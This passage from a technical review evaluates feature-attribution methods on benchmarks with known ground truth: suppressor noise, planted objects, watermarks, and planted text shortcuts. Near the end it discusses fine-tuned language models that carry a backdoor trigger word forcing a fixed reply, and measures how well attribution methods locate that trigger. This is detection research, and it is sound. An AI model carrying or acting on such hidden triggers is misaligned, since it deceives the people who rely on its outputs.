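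For comparison, they also scored four "explanations" that ignore the network: two edge filters, random numbers, and the image itself. The Laplace filter, which highlights abrupt changes in brightness, beat nearly all 16 methods on moving pieces and on exclusive-or when the background was blurred.

The attribution methods compare badly with the edge filter here, but the images suit the filter. The edges of a piece are much sharper than anything in a blurred background, so the filter finds the piece easily. It would give the same map for an untrained network, so it doesn't explain the network's output. The result still shows that the attributions were poor guides to where the pieces were.

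No attribution method was best across the tasks. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task and best of all on exclusive-or, where both pieces are in fixed places in every image, but poorly when the pieces moved. The type of network also mattered. On moving pieces against a blurred background, attributions were much better for the convolutional network than for the fully connected one. The networks were 100% and 99.5% accurate, respectively, so comparing accuracies alone would not have revealed this difference.

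Most methods did worse on blurred backgrounds than on independent noise, which Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressors. But they also adjusted the strength of the pieces to keep each task solvable, which confounds the comparison. In the moving task, the piece made up 57.5% of the mixture with independent noise but only 37.5% with blurred noise, and a fainter piece might receive less attribution even without suppressors. In the exclusive-or task, the piece made up 10% with both backgrounds.

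The ground truth for exclusive-or also poses a difficulty. A pixel in the T is bright in half the images of each class and dark in the other half, so no single pixel is statistically related to the label. Under the rule that a feature should get a score only if it has such a relation, the correct map would be blank. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting pixels linked to the label "by construction". That is sensible, but it departs from the rule that motivated the test.

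They also did not measure how much each network relied on the background. They count a score on a background pixel as an error, but the score may be correct if the network uses that pixel to remove noise.

### Removing the correlations before training

One remedy for suppressors created by correlations is to remove the correlations from the data. Whitening does this with a linear transformation that also gives all features equal variance. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, applied five such transformations to small XAI-TRIS images with blurred backgrounds, trained new networks, and ran 16 attribution methods. The three best transformations brought the average scores almost back to the level for independent noise. The other two helped less, and the gains varied between methods and networks.

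In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.8, whitening reduces the suppressor's influence without removing it. The most common version, which changes the features as little as possible, changes the weights from 0.70 and −0.71 to 0.74 and −0.29. The new second feature is $1.64x_2 - 0.32x_1$, so it contains some of the signal. A nonzero score for it is therefore no longer a false positive, but the score applies to this mixture rather than to $x_2$ itself. Like any remedy that requires retraining, whitening can't be used to explain a model that is already in use.

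### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapted the pattern method to individual predictions of an existing model. Their method, PatternLocal, works as follows:

1. Fit a linear model around the input with LIME or a similar method. Call its weights $w$.
2. Take real rows from the training data and weight them by how close they are to the input.
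3. Compute the linear model's output, $\tilde y = w \cdot x$, for each row.
4. Score each feature by its weighted covariance with that output:

$$a_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\text{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when few rows lie near the input.

One example is a version of exclusive-or with a suppressor. The features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ are independent, and the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The model recovers the product by computing $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. If $s_1 = 2$, $s_2 = 1$ and $d = 3$, the input is (5, −2, 3) and the gradient of this product is (1, 2, 1). The gradient gives the suppressor, $x_3$, the same score as $x_1$, whereas PatternLocal's scores are proportional to (1, 2, 0).

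Gjølbye and colleagues present this zero as a general result for any kernel that depends only on distance, but their proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which change when rows are weighted by their distance from the input. If all three hidden variables have a variance of 1 and the kernel is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the scores are proportional to (0.58, 0.92, 0.17). As the kernel narrows further, the scores return to the proportions of the gradient. Widening PatternLocal's kernel therefore helps remove suppressors, but it also moves the explanation further from the prediction it is supposed to explain.

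On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on exclusive-or and on moving pieces, although the edge filters matched or beat it on moving pieces with blurred backgrounds. Gjølbye and colleagues also made a cleaner comparison than the original XAI-TRIS study did, by keeping the strength of the pieces fixed in small exclusive-or images while gradually replacing independent noise with blurred noise. PatternLocal stayed steady and every other method got worse, which is good evidence that the correlated noise itself caused the decline.

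The size of PatternLocal's advantage is harder to judge because of how the researchers chose its settings. For each dataset, they tried 200 combinations and kept the one whose attributions were closest to the known answer on validation images, which nobody could do with real data. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust, LIME had one, and DeepLIFT had none.

A second test used brain scans with artificial lesions. The network had to tell compact lesions from irregular ones, and the lesions were the correct region. PatternLocal and LIME scored image patches, while the other methods scored pixels. Lower is better for both measures in the table. The last two columns count only attributions above 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

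| Method | Earth mover's distance | Share outside lesions | Distance, top scores only | Share outside, top scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.102 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.554 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.103 | 0.897 | 0.171 | 0.569 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

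With all attributions included, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and worse than Integrated Gradients and even the edge filter. It had the smallest distance only when the researchers kept just the top scores. They consider this comparison more realistic, since people usually look at the most important patches. But even then, 83% of PatternLocal's attribution fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients. The figure for Integrated Gradients varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 0.43, because its top scores were sometimes almost all inside the lesions and sometimes almost all outside. Using patches put PatternLocal at a disadvantage on this measure, because a patch that contains part of a lesion usually contains healthy tissue too.

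### Does the model use the noise?

The studies above count attribution to a suppressor as a mistake. Whether it is one depends on a dispute about what attributions are for.

Haufe and colleagues require that any feature with a nonzero score be statistically associated with the label. This is only a minimum requirement, since a method that always returned zero would meet it. They argue from how people read attributions. Wilming and colleagues describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, while the disease is equally common in both. A model that corrects for sex diagnoses the disease better, but a clinician who sees a high score for sex may conclude that sex is linked to the disease, or may reject a good model because it seems to rely on something irrelevant.

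The opposing view is that the model does use the suppressor, and an explanation of the model should report this. This follows from Janzing and colleagues' argument for the marginal rule, which is that only the numbers the program receives matter. In the two-sensor example, if the noise sensor breaks and reports 0 instead of 3, the model's output rises from 1 to 4, as the score of −3 implies. An engineer who had seen a score of 0 would not expect the output to change.

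But if the noise itself had been 0, both sensor readings would have changed. The input would have been (1, 0) and the output would still have been 1. The model reads $x_2$ so that the noise won't affect its output. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

The two sides are therefore answering different questions about the input (4, 3):

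| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What if the program had received 0 for $x_2$? | The output would rise from 1 to 4 |
| What if there had been no noise? | The output would stay at 1 |
| Does $x_2$ alone help to predict the label? | No |
| Does $x_2$ help once $x_1$ is known? | Yes, it reveals the label |

Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP address the first question, and their answers are exact for this model. The pattern method gives the right score for the second and third questions. Conditional SHAP mixes the answers to the third and fourth by averaging over the two orders.

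The usual objection to the marginal rule is that it relies on impossible data, and this applies to the first question. The input (4, 0) would require a label of 4, but the label is always 1 or −1. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland reject the marginal rule for risk management on these grounds, because it can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features. The score of −3 is an example, since the output is never larger than 1. The objection isn't decisive, though, because broken sensors, typing errors and deliberate tampering all produce inputs that never appear in normal data.

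### Association with the label isn't enough either

Haufe's own group has since found a gap in the requirement. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) point out that scoring each feature by its own association with the label misses interactions. In their example, the label is the product of two independent features. If each feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability, neither is associated with the label, yet together they determine it. The paper prints the example with values of 0 and 1, for which it fails. The XAI-TRIS exclusive-or task presents the same difficulty.

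Considering features together gives suppressors importance again. Martin and Haufe imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their model, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 130 after 10 grams of carbohydrate suggests diabetes, because the expected readings are 89 without the disease and 129 with it. The same reading after 100 grams suggests a healthy patient, because the expected readings are then 125 and 165. Conditional Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. This inference is correct, but it does not mean that large breakfasts prevent diabetes.

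Their solution is to observe the feature being scored but treat the others as if someone had set them by hand. If someone sets glucose by hand, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast provides no information about the disease and scores zero. The interacting features in the product example keep their scores.

The calculation requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and people rarely have one for the problems where they use neural networks. The formula also uses the label rather than a model's output, so it measures how informative the features are about diabetes and gives the same result for two models that use breakfast quite differently.

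### Which use needs which score

Chen and colleagues tested both of their examples, the loan applicant and the biologist. For the loan example, they trained a model to predict defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was certain in advance because, in their model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change in the score (the log-odds of default) from setting that feature to its average.

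Changing a model's inputs can change its decision without changing the outcome. In the two-sensor example, the smallest change that makes the model undecided about (4, 3) moves the input to (3.5, 3.5), which alters the noise reading as much as the signal reading. Neither alteration would affect the true label. Haufe and colleagues warn that recommendations based on such changes apply only to the model's output, and that acting on them to change a patient's health would be irresponsible. A statistical association wouldn't be enough either, since treating a symptom may not cure the disease.

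For the biologist's case, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso model, which tends to give weight to one gene in a correlated group and little or none to the rest. Conditional Shapley values ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than marginal ones did, because they shared credit within each group. Marginal values also improved when the researchers used a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

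The experiment favours conditional values for discovery, but it deliberately excluded suppressors. Chen and colleagues call conditional values "true to the data", yet these values fail Haufe and colleagues' requirement, as the score of 0.29 for pure noise shows. A biologist worried about suppressors would need the pattern method or a direct test of each gene against the response.

Scores faithful to the model are suited to people who have to run, repair or contest it. A developer can use them to see which inputs the model needs, and an engineer can use them to see what will happen when a sensor fails. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to find every feature a model uses so they can drop the others. Scores tied to the label are suited to people who want to learn about the world, such as a researcher looking for signs of a disease.

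Checking a model for faults requires knowing both whether the model uses a feature and whether that feature is associated with the outcome. Suppose a regulator finds that a hiring model gives sex a large score. The model may be favouring one sex, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another feature, such as a test on which men and women with equal ability get different results. A model-faithful score can't distinguish these cases, while a method that gives suppressors zero might hide that the model uses the column. The regulator can check whether sex is associated with job performance in the training data without an attribution method. Even then, as Haufe and colleagues stress, explaining why the model uses the column requires knowing how the data arose. *Feature salience* (2026) finds another source of misleading scores in images with watermarks.

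## Images with planted objects and watermarks

A designer who pastes an object into a photograph knows exactly which pixels it covers, but it is harder to know how much a trained network uses those pixels, because the rest of the photograph contains many other clues it could use.

### Objects that a network can do without

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, avoided this problem by comparing attributions instead of specifying their correct values. Their collection, BAM, has 100,000 images in which objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, appear equally often in ten kinds of scene. A network that recognises scenes doesn't need the objects, and its accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5% when Yang and Kim removed them. A pasted object should therefore get less attribution than the scenery it hides. The plain gradient met this expectation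 most often, along with Grad-CAM, which scores coarse regions using the activations and gradients of the network's last convolutional layer.

Yang and Kim also adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog so that it still looked like a dog but barely changed the network's output. Apart from the gradient and Grad-CAM, most methods, including Integrated Gradients, gave the dog much more attribution than the scenery it covered in over 80% of the images. Yang and Kim suspect that the cause is the common practice of multiplying attributions by the input, since a conspicuous dog changes the input even if it barely changes the output.

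This test is harsh on Integrated Gradients because Yang and Kim kept only the positive scores. If half of the dog's pixels raise the output by 3 and the other half lower it by 3, the output stays the same, and scores of 3 and −3 are correct. Yang and Kim would have counted the 3 and dropped the −3.

In another experiment, Yang and Kim put a dog in every image of some scenes and varied the number of scenes from one to ten. The fewer scenes have a dog, the more useful it is for identifying the scene. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could ignore the dog and recognise the scene from the background. Yang and Kim's networks did use the dog when it appeared in six scenes or fewer, since removing it lowered their accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points. With seven or more scenes, removing it made almost no difference. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog followed this pattern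 closely, while those of the other pixel-scoring methods changed much less.

### More objects and more complicated rules

In later tests, networks had to combine information about several objects. In CLEVR-XAI, by Arras, Osman and Samek (2022), a network answers questions about computer-generated scenes of simple solids, and the correct region consists of the objects the question is about.

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) varied the rule that connects the objects to the label. Their test, SMERF, uses small black images that can contain a white letter (A or B), a large white box and a small white box. Under a simple rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present. Under one of the complex rules, an image with the large box is labeled 1 only if it also contains the small box, and an image without the large box is labeled 1 only if the letter is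 B. Kim and colleagues trained a network for each of seven rules and confirmed that it was at least 90% accurate on every combination of objects.

They then measured how much of the attribution fell on the objects that mattered. Under the two simple rules, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and several other methods placed more than half of their attribution on those objects on average. The share fell as more irrelevant objects appeared, even though the rule stayed the same. Under the five complex rules, the average was lower for every method, and the best ones barely reached one half. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object regardless of the rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps.

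The black background probably helped some methods. Integrated Gradients with a black reference and input times gradient both give black pixels a score of zero, so all their attribution falls on the white objects. If the image contains only one object, they get a perfect share even if they describe the network poorly. The plain gradient can give black pixels nonzero scores, and it did badly. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst-case share was far below one half, even for the simple rules.

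The complex rules also raise the familiar problem of dividing credit. Take the complex rule above and an image with the large box and a B but no small box. The label is 0 whatever the letter is, so Kim and colleagues count attribution to the letter as an error. But relative to a black image, the letter has a nonzero Shapley value. Suppose the network outputs 1/2 for the black image, which it never saw in training:

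| Objects present | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| Letter B | 1 |
| Large box | 0 |
| Both | 0 |

Adding the letter first raises the output by 1/2, and adding it second changes nothing, so its score is 1/4. The box's score is −3/4. An exact calculation would therefore put a quarter of the attribution, in absolute value, on the letter, which counts as irrelevant in the test. For this rule, 13 of the 15 method variants had their lowest share on this combination of objects. The way credit is divided can't fully explain this, though, because most variants gave the letter more attribution than the box.

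### Artefacts in photographs of birds

Zhou and colleagues used real photographs and reassigned the labels at random, so that only a planted artefact could predict them. The artefact was a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. They trained 100 networks to tell pairs of similar bird species apart, and about 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. Nearly all the attribution for these networks should have fallen on the region the artefact could alter.

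None of the five methods tested, which included SHAP and LIME but not Integrated Gradients, came close to this consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its attribution on a region that covered 40% of the image, so a pixel inside the region got roughly three times as much as one outside it. Its performance depended strongly on the type of artefact.

The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a network can base its prediction on either. This is partly because LIME greys out patches of the image, which can hide a watermark but can't add one.

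Zhou and colleagues also made faint and obvious versions of each artefact. The networks relied on the artefact in every version, so its visibility should not have affected the scores. But SHAP gave more attribution to more visible watermarks. This makes SHAP less useful for finding hidden faults, because people can spot an obvious watermark without help.

A further test kept a fraction $r$ of the original labels, so that the bird itself also carried some information. Shapley values determined the artefact's correct share of the attribution. With $r = 0.7$, a network can reach 100% accuracy using the artefact alone, at most 70% using the bird alone, and 50% using neither. The artefact adds 50 points of accuracy if it comes first and at least 30 if it comes second, an average of at least 40. The bird adds at most 20 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of at most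 10. The artefact should therefore get at least 80% of the attribution.

Many of the measured shares fell outside this range, even for SHAP, and Zhou and colleagues find this concerning. But their calculation divides a network's accuracy over a whole dataset, while SHAP divides the network's output for one image. The resulting shares can differ, so the mismatch is weaker evidence against SHAP than SHAP's results with random labels.

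### When attribution to the background is correct

Lee and colleagues tested three gradient-based methods on their images of shapes and dinosaurs. They used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and a vision transformer, which can compare patches from anywhere in the image. The background gives a clue to the object only in the imbalanced images. The table shows the share of attribution inside the object's mask, averaged over five training runs.

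| | Convolutional, balanced | Convolutional, imbalanced | Transformer, balanced | Transformer, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.949 | 0.531 | 0.675 | 0.491 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.944 | 0.522 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Input times gradient | 0.955 | 0.497 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Accuracy of the network | 86% | 93% | 82% | 96% |

Both networks predicted the object more accurately on the imbalanced images, presumably because they used the background as an extra clue. If a network takes half of its evidence from the background, an attribution method should put about half of its attribution there. The lower shares on these images therefore don't mean that the methods became less accurate. A share of 0.531 may describe the second network as well as 0.949 describes the first.

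The variation between training runs fits this interpretation. For the convolutional network, the standard deviation of the Integrated Gradients share was 0.215 on imbalanced images and 0.046 on balanced ones. The networks from some runs may have relied on the background, and those from other runs mostly on the object. Putting each object on a background that usually goes with a different object would show whether the prediction follows the object or the background.

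The transformer's 0.675 on balanced images is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer spreads its attention more widely because nothing in its design favours nearby pixels. If so, the attributions are right and the network does respond to the background. With only 2,400 training images, it could have memorised some backgrounds. But the methods may also work less well on transformers, and we can't tell these explanations apart from the share alone.

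DeepLIFT and input times gradient have identical results on the transformer, including standard deviations. This suggests that the software never applied DeepLIFT's special rule there. Without that rule, and with an all-zero reference, DeepLIFT reduces to input times gradient.

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed six kinds of shape on crowded drawings from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class had the same mix of backgrounds, and the networks were about 99% accurate, which makes attribution to the background harder to justify. The paper counts any such attribution as an error, but some of it could be correct, because a network can detect the outline of a hollow circle only by comparing it with the pixels next to it. The border in Lee and colleagues' masks allows for this.

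Domeniconi and colleagues used their images mainly to test indirect checks of attributions. One popular check, Average Drop, keeps only the highlighted parts of an image and measures how much the network's confidence falls. Its scores correlated more weakly with the known answers than those of any other check. A map that highlights every pixel gets the best possible score because the image stays unchanged.

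### What patches contribute to LIME's ranking score

The order of the methods depends on the score used for the white silhouettes that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues made from the FunnyBirds cartoons. "Similarity" in the table means distribution similarity. The AUC depends only on how the pixels are ranked, and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Similarity (higher is better) | AUC (higher is better) | Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is better) |
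|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

RISE is a perturbation-based method that covers the image with random masks. LIME is last on similarity and first on the other two scores.

LIME's high AUC comes largely from its superpixels, patches of pixels that share a single score. On a white bird against black, these patches separate the bird from the background almost perfectly. In this test, LIME switches patches off by painting them black. This doesn't change patches that are already black, so the background scores near zero, and whole areas of the bird rank above it. KernelSHAP uses the same kind of patches and has the second-highest AUC.

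A high AUC therefore shows that a method found the bird, but not that it found the parts that mattered. Suppose a wing should get 90% of the credit and a tail of equal size 10%, and a method swaps the two. Every pixel in both parts still ranks above the background, so the AUC barely drops, while the similarity is only 0.2. The silhouette would score very well on AUC if used as an explanation, since its white pixels all have higher values than its black ones.

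Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the low AUC of the gradient-based methods to a bias towards the centre of the image. This explanation is plausible for the plain gradient but not for Integrated Gradients. If the network receives black as 0, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference must give the black background zero attribution. An AUC of 0.510 would then mean that many of the bird's pixels scored no higher than zero.

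The similarity of 0.380 is also an average of widely varying scores, with a standard deviation of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. At least two-thirds of the images must therefore have scored below 0.2 or above 0.8. Integrated Gradients matched the ground truth well on some silhouettes and hardly at all on others, so the difference of 0.09 between its average and LIME's is of little use in choosing a method for a given image. KernelSHAP's results come from only 25 samples per image, compared with 1,500 for LIME.

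### A watermark on cats and dogs

Some of the best-known evidence for attribution methods comes from a 2019 study, recounted in *Feature salience*, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues used Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) to explain a network that distinguished horses from cars. LRP passes the output backward through the network and divides each unit's score among the units that feed it. It highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than in the other, and many people took this as proof that attributions can expose shortcuts. The result supports that conclusion only if LRP would not have highlighted a watermark unrelated to the class.

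*Feature salience* tests this assumption with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. The researchers overlaid a light, translucent logo with text near the top of some images and trained networks in three settings:

- Linked: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- Balanced: half of the images in each class had it.
- Absent: no training image had it.

The networks in the linked setting learned to use the watermark. Their AUC, the chance that they ranked a random dog image above a random cat image, was 0.92 on test images with the same link. It fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks from the balanced setting had an AUC of about 0.89 on all three kinds of test image.

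The researchers then prepared every test image with and without the watermark and ran five attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, two variants of LRP, and Deconvolution, which sends signals backward through the network and keeps only the positive ones. For each image, they divided the average absolute attribution of the watermark's pixels by the average for all pixels. A ratio of 1 means that the two averages were equal.

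The first three columns of numbers show the average ratio for dog images with the watermark. The last two show how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains ($R^2$).

| Method | Linked | Balanced | Absent | Explained by the watermark's presence | Explained by its link to the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 64% | 2% |
| GradientSHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 63% | 2% |
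| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 | 54% | 3% |
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 45% | 2% |
| Laplace edge filter | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 39% | 0% |
| The image itself | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 51% | 0% |

The last two rows don't depend on the network, so their ratios are the same in every setting. Without the watermark, the five methods gave ratios between 0.97 and 1.24 for the same area. The results were similar when the researchers put the watermark in a different place in each image.

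The ratio is 1.80 in a network that uses the watermark as a clue to the class and 1.64 in one that doesn't, so someone looking for shortcuts would have trouble telling the two networks apart. Lapuschkin and colleagues were right that their network's data contained a shortcut, but the highlighted watermark alone would not have proved it. The drop in AUC from 0.92 to 0.79 did reveal the shortcut, and measuring it required no attribution method.

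### How much depends on the network

The researchers' own results don't fully support their stronger conclusion that attributions mostly reflect how much a feature stands out in the test image, largely independently of the model. The figure of at most 3% comes from comparing only the linked and balanced settings. If the analysis includes networks that never saw a watermark in training, the training setting explains between 8% and 31% of the variation. All the networks received the same test images, so the rise from 1.64 to 2.31 for Integrated Gradients must come from differences between the networks. The researchers do accept that what a network has learned has some effect on the attributions.

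The high ratios in the absent setting may be correct. These networks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean images, 0.87 when half of the images in each class had the watermark, and 0.85 when the watermark was linked to the class. The unfamiliar watermark evidently changed their outputs, so a faithful explanation of the function should give it some attribution.

A network from the balanced setting may also have to process the watermark. The logo can cover part of an animal, and the network may use the logo's pixels to work out what lies underneath. In that case, the pixels are suppressors. The researchers acknowledge this and warn that "correcting" such a network could make it worse. Suppression can't explain the whole pattern, because it would make the ratios higher in the balanced setting than in the absent one, and they were lower.

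Ignoring signs removes another possible difference between the networks. Suppose four watermark pixels each raise the score for "dog" by 1 in a network that uses the shortcut. In a network that has learned to cancel the watermark, two of them might raise the score by 1 and two might lower it by 1. The signed totals are 4 and 0, but the absolute values add up to 4 in both networks. The study's results therefore apply to the common heatmaps that show only the size of each score, and do not show whether signed scores would distinguish the two networks.

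### Bright pixels and the zero reference

Much of what the study calls salience results from the choice of reference. GradientSHAP used an all-zero reference, which is also the default in Captum's version of Integrated Gradients. In these images, zero means black. Both methods multiply a gradient by a pixel's difference from black, so brighter pixels get larger scores if the gradients are equal.

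The watermark makes pixels much brighter, turning a brightness of $x$ into $1 - w(1 - x)$, where $w$ is between 0.2 and 0.4. With $w = 0.3$, a dark pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.76. Its difference from black grows by a factor of 3.8, and so does its Integrated Gradients score if the average gradient stays the same. If gradients were equally large everywhere, the ratio for Integrated Gradients would equal that of the image itself, 1.39. The measured ratio in the balanced setting is 1.64, so brightness accounts for much of the effect but not all of it.

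In their most informative experiment, the researchers reversed the colour code, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures looked the same, and newly trained networks were just as accurate. Yet with GradientSHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the ratio in every setting. With Integrated Gradients, it lowered the ratio in the linked and balanced settings and had no visible effect in the absent one. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra attribution, which suggests that they respond more to its edges.

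This reversal follows from the definition of Integrated Gradients. Under the new code, an all-zero reference is a white image, and a light watermark is close to white. The pixel in the example now goes from 0.8 to 0.24, so it moves closer to the reference instead of further away. The watermark stands out to people just as much as before, so "salience" is a misleading name for this effect, and "distance from the reference" is a better one.

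To test whether a network relies on a watermark, a better reference would be the same photograph without it. Integrated Gradients then gives zero to every pixel outside the watermark, and its scores add up to the change in output that the watermark causes. This total should usually favour "dog" in a network that uses the shortcut, and should be close to zero in one that has learned to correct for the watermark. However, this test is only possible for watermarks that are already known.

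### Changing the lightness of the whole image

A second experiment in *Feature salience* altered entire images instead of adding an object. It used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, stored as hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. In the linked setting, the researchers darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. In the balanced setting, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the third setting, all training images had normal lightness.

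The shortcut was stronger than the watermark. Networks from the linked setting had an AUC of 0.97 on images with the same link but only 0.64 on balanced ones. The researchers then measured the share of attribution that went to the lightness channel. With every method except Deconvolution, this share was higher in brightened images and lower in darkened ones, whatever the network had learned. In the linked setting, the shares should have been similar, because a dark image was as strong a clue to "animal" as a bright one was to "vehicle".

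Deconvolution, which doesn't multiply its scores by the input, came closest to this. In the linked setting, it gave lightness slightly more attribution in both darkened and brightened images. It showed no clear difference in the other two settings.

Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP again show the pattern expected from a zero reference. The average lightness was 1/3 in the darkened images, 1/2 in the normal ones and 2/3 in the brightened ones. With the same gradients, the lightness channel would score on average twice as high in a brightened image as in a darkened one. If the reference had a lightness of 1/2, the darkened and brightened images would be the same average distance from it, and any remaining difference in their scores would have to come from the network.

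## Text and time series

Integrated Gradients averages derivatives along a line from a reference input to the actual input. In an image, the points on this line are possible inputs, because a pixel can take any brightness in between, but this isn't true of text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by an embedding. The point halfway between the embeddings of "dog" and a blank space doesn't correspond to any token, and the model wasn't trained on anything like it. LIME and SHAP remove or replace entire tokens, so their altered texts may be ungrammatical but still consist of real tokens.

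Values in a time series can change gradually, but neighbouring time steps usually carry the same information. Suppose a network outputs the highest value in a recording that stays at 5 for three steps and is 0 otherwise. Setting any one of the three steps to 0 leaves the output at 5, so ablation gives each a score of 0, while the Shapley value gives each 5/3.

### A trigger word in a language model

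Lee and colleagues ran five methods on their two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which reply with a single Chinese character when a prompt contains "Bumfuzzle". The table shows the trigger word's share of the positive attribution, so a perfect score is 1.

| Method | More reliable model | Less reliable model |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 1.000 | 0.078 |
| Shapley values from random orders | 0.669 | 0.057 |
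| LIME | 0.367 | 0.018 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.135 | 0.013 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.040 | −0.006 |

The test's design suits ablation. As long as the trigger is present, the more reliable model gives the same reply whatever else the prompt contains, so removing any other word changes nothing. Ablation removes one word at a time, so it never measures the effects of the other words when the trigger is absent.

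The Shapley value does include those effects. Suppose the output is the logarithm of the character's probability, and it is 0 whenever the trigger is present. Without the trigger, it is −20, plus 10 if the prompt contains word A and minus 6 if it contains word B. For a prompt with all three, ablation gives 16 to the trigger and 0 to A and B, so the trigger's share is 1. The exact Shapley values are 18, 5 and −3, so its share is 18/23, or 0.78. Some of the gap between 1.000 and 0.669 may therefore reflect what the Shapley value measures rather than an error.

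Lee and colleagues blame the low scores of LIME and KernelSHAP on the model's non-linearity. Yet a model that only checked for one token would be linear in the masks, and both methods could fit it exactly. The rule becomes harder to fit if the software splits "Bumfuzzle" into several tokens, because the reply then depends on all the pieces being present. The other words' effects when the trigger is absent would also make the function non-linear.

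They attribute the Integrated Gradients result to the lack of halfway points between tokens. This is plausible, but a steep function could have a similar effect. A model that detects one word has to switch its reply somewhere between the blank reference token and the trigger, and a sum over evenly spaced points can miss or exaggerate a sudden rise. The share also varied widely between prompts, with a mean of 0.040 and a standard deviation of 0.239.

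The scores on the less reliable model are harder to interpret. Both versions apparently gave the trained reply whenever the trigger appeared, so they probably differ in how much the rest of the prompt affects the probability of that reply. Small scores add up in a long prompt. If the trigger scores 10 and 120 other tokens score 1 each, the trigger's share is only 0.077, even though it ranks first.

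### Planted shortcuts in text classifiers

An earlier test checked only whether the planted tokens came top of the ranking. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial tokens to film reviews and to comments labelled as toxic or harmless. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- Token in context: the same two tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
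- Ordered pair: two tokens appear together, and their order determines the label.

They trained two kinds of network on a mixture of original and altered texts. One was an LSTM, which reads tokens in sequence, and the other was BERT, a transformer that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of text. Both got at least 99.7% of the altered test examples right. Networks trained only on the original texts did no better than chance on those examples, so the shortcut was the only way to succeed.

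The table shows precision among the one or two highest-scored tokens for short film reviews, about 20 tokens long.

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
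| Integrated Gradients, special-token reference | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
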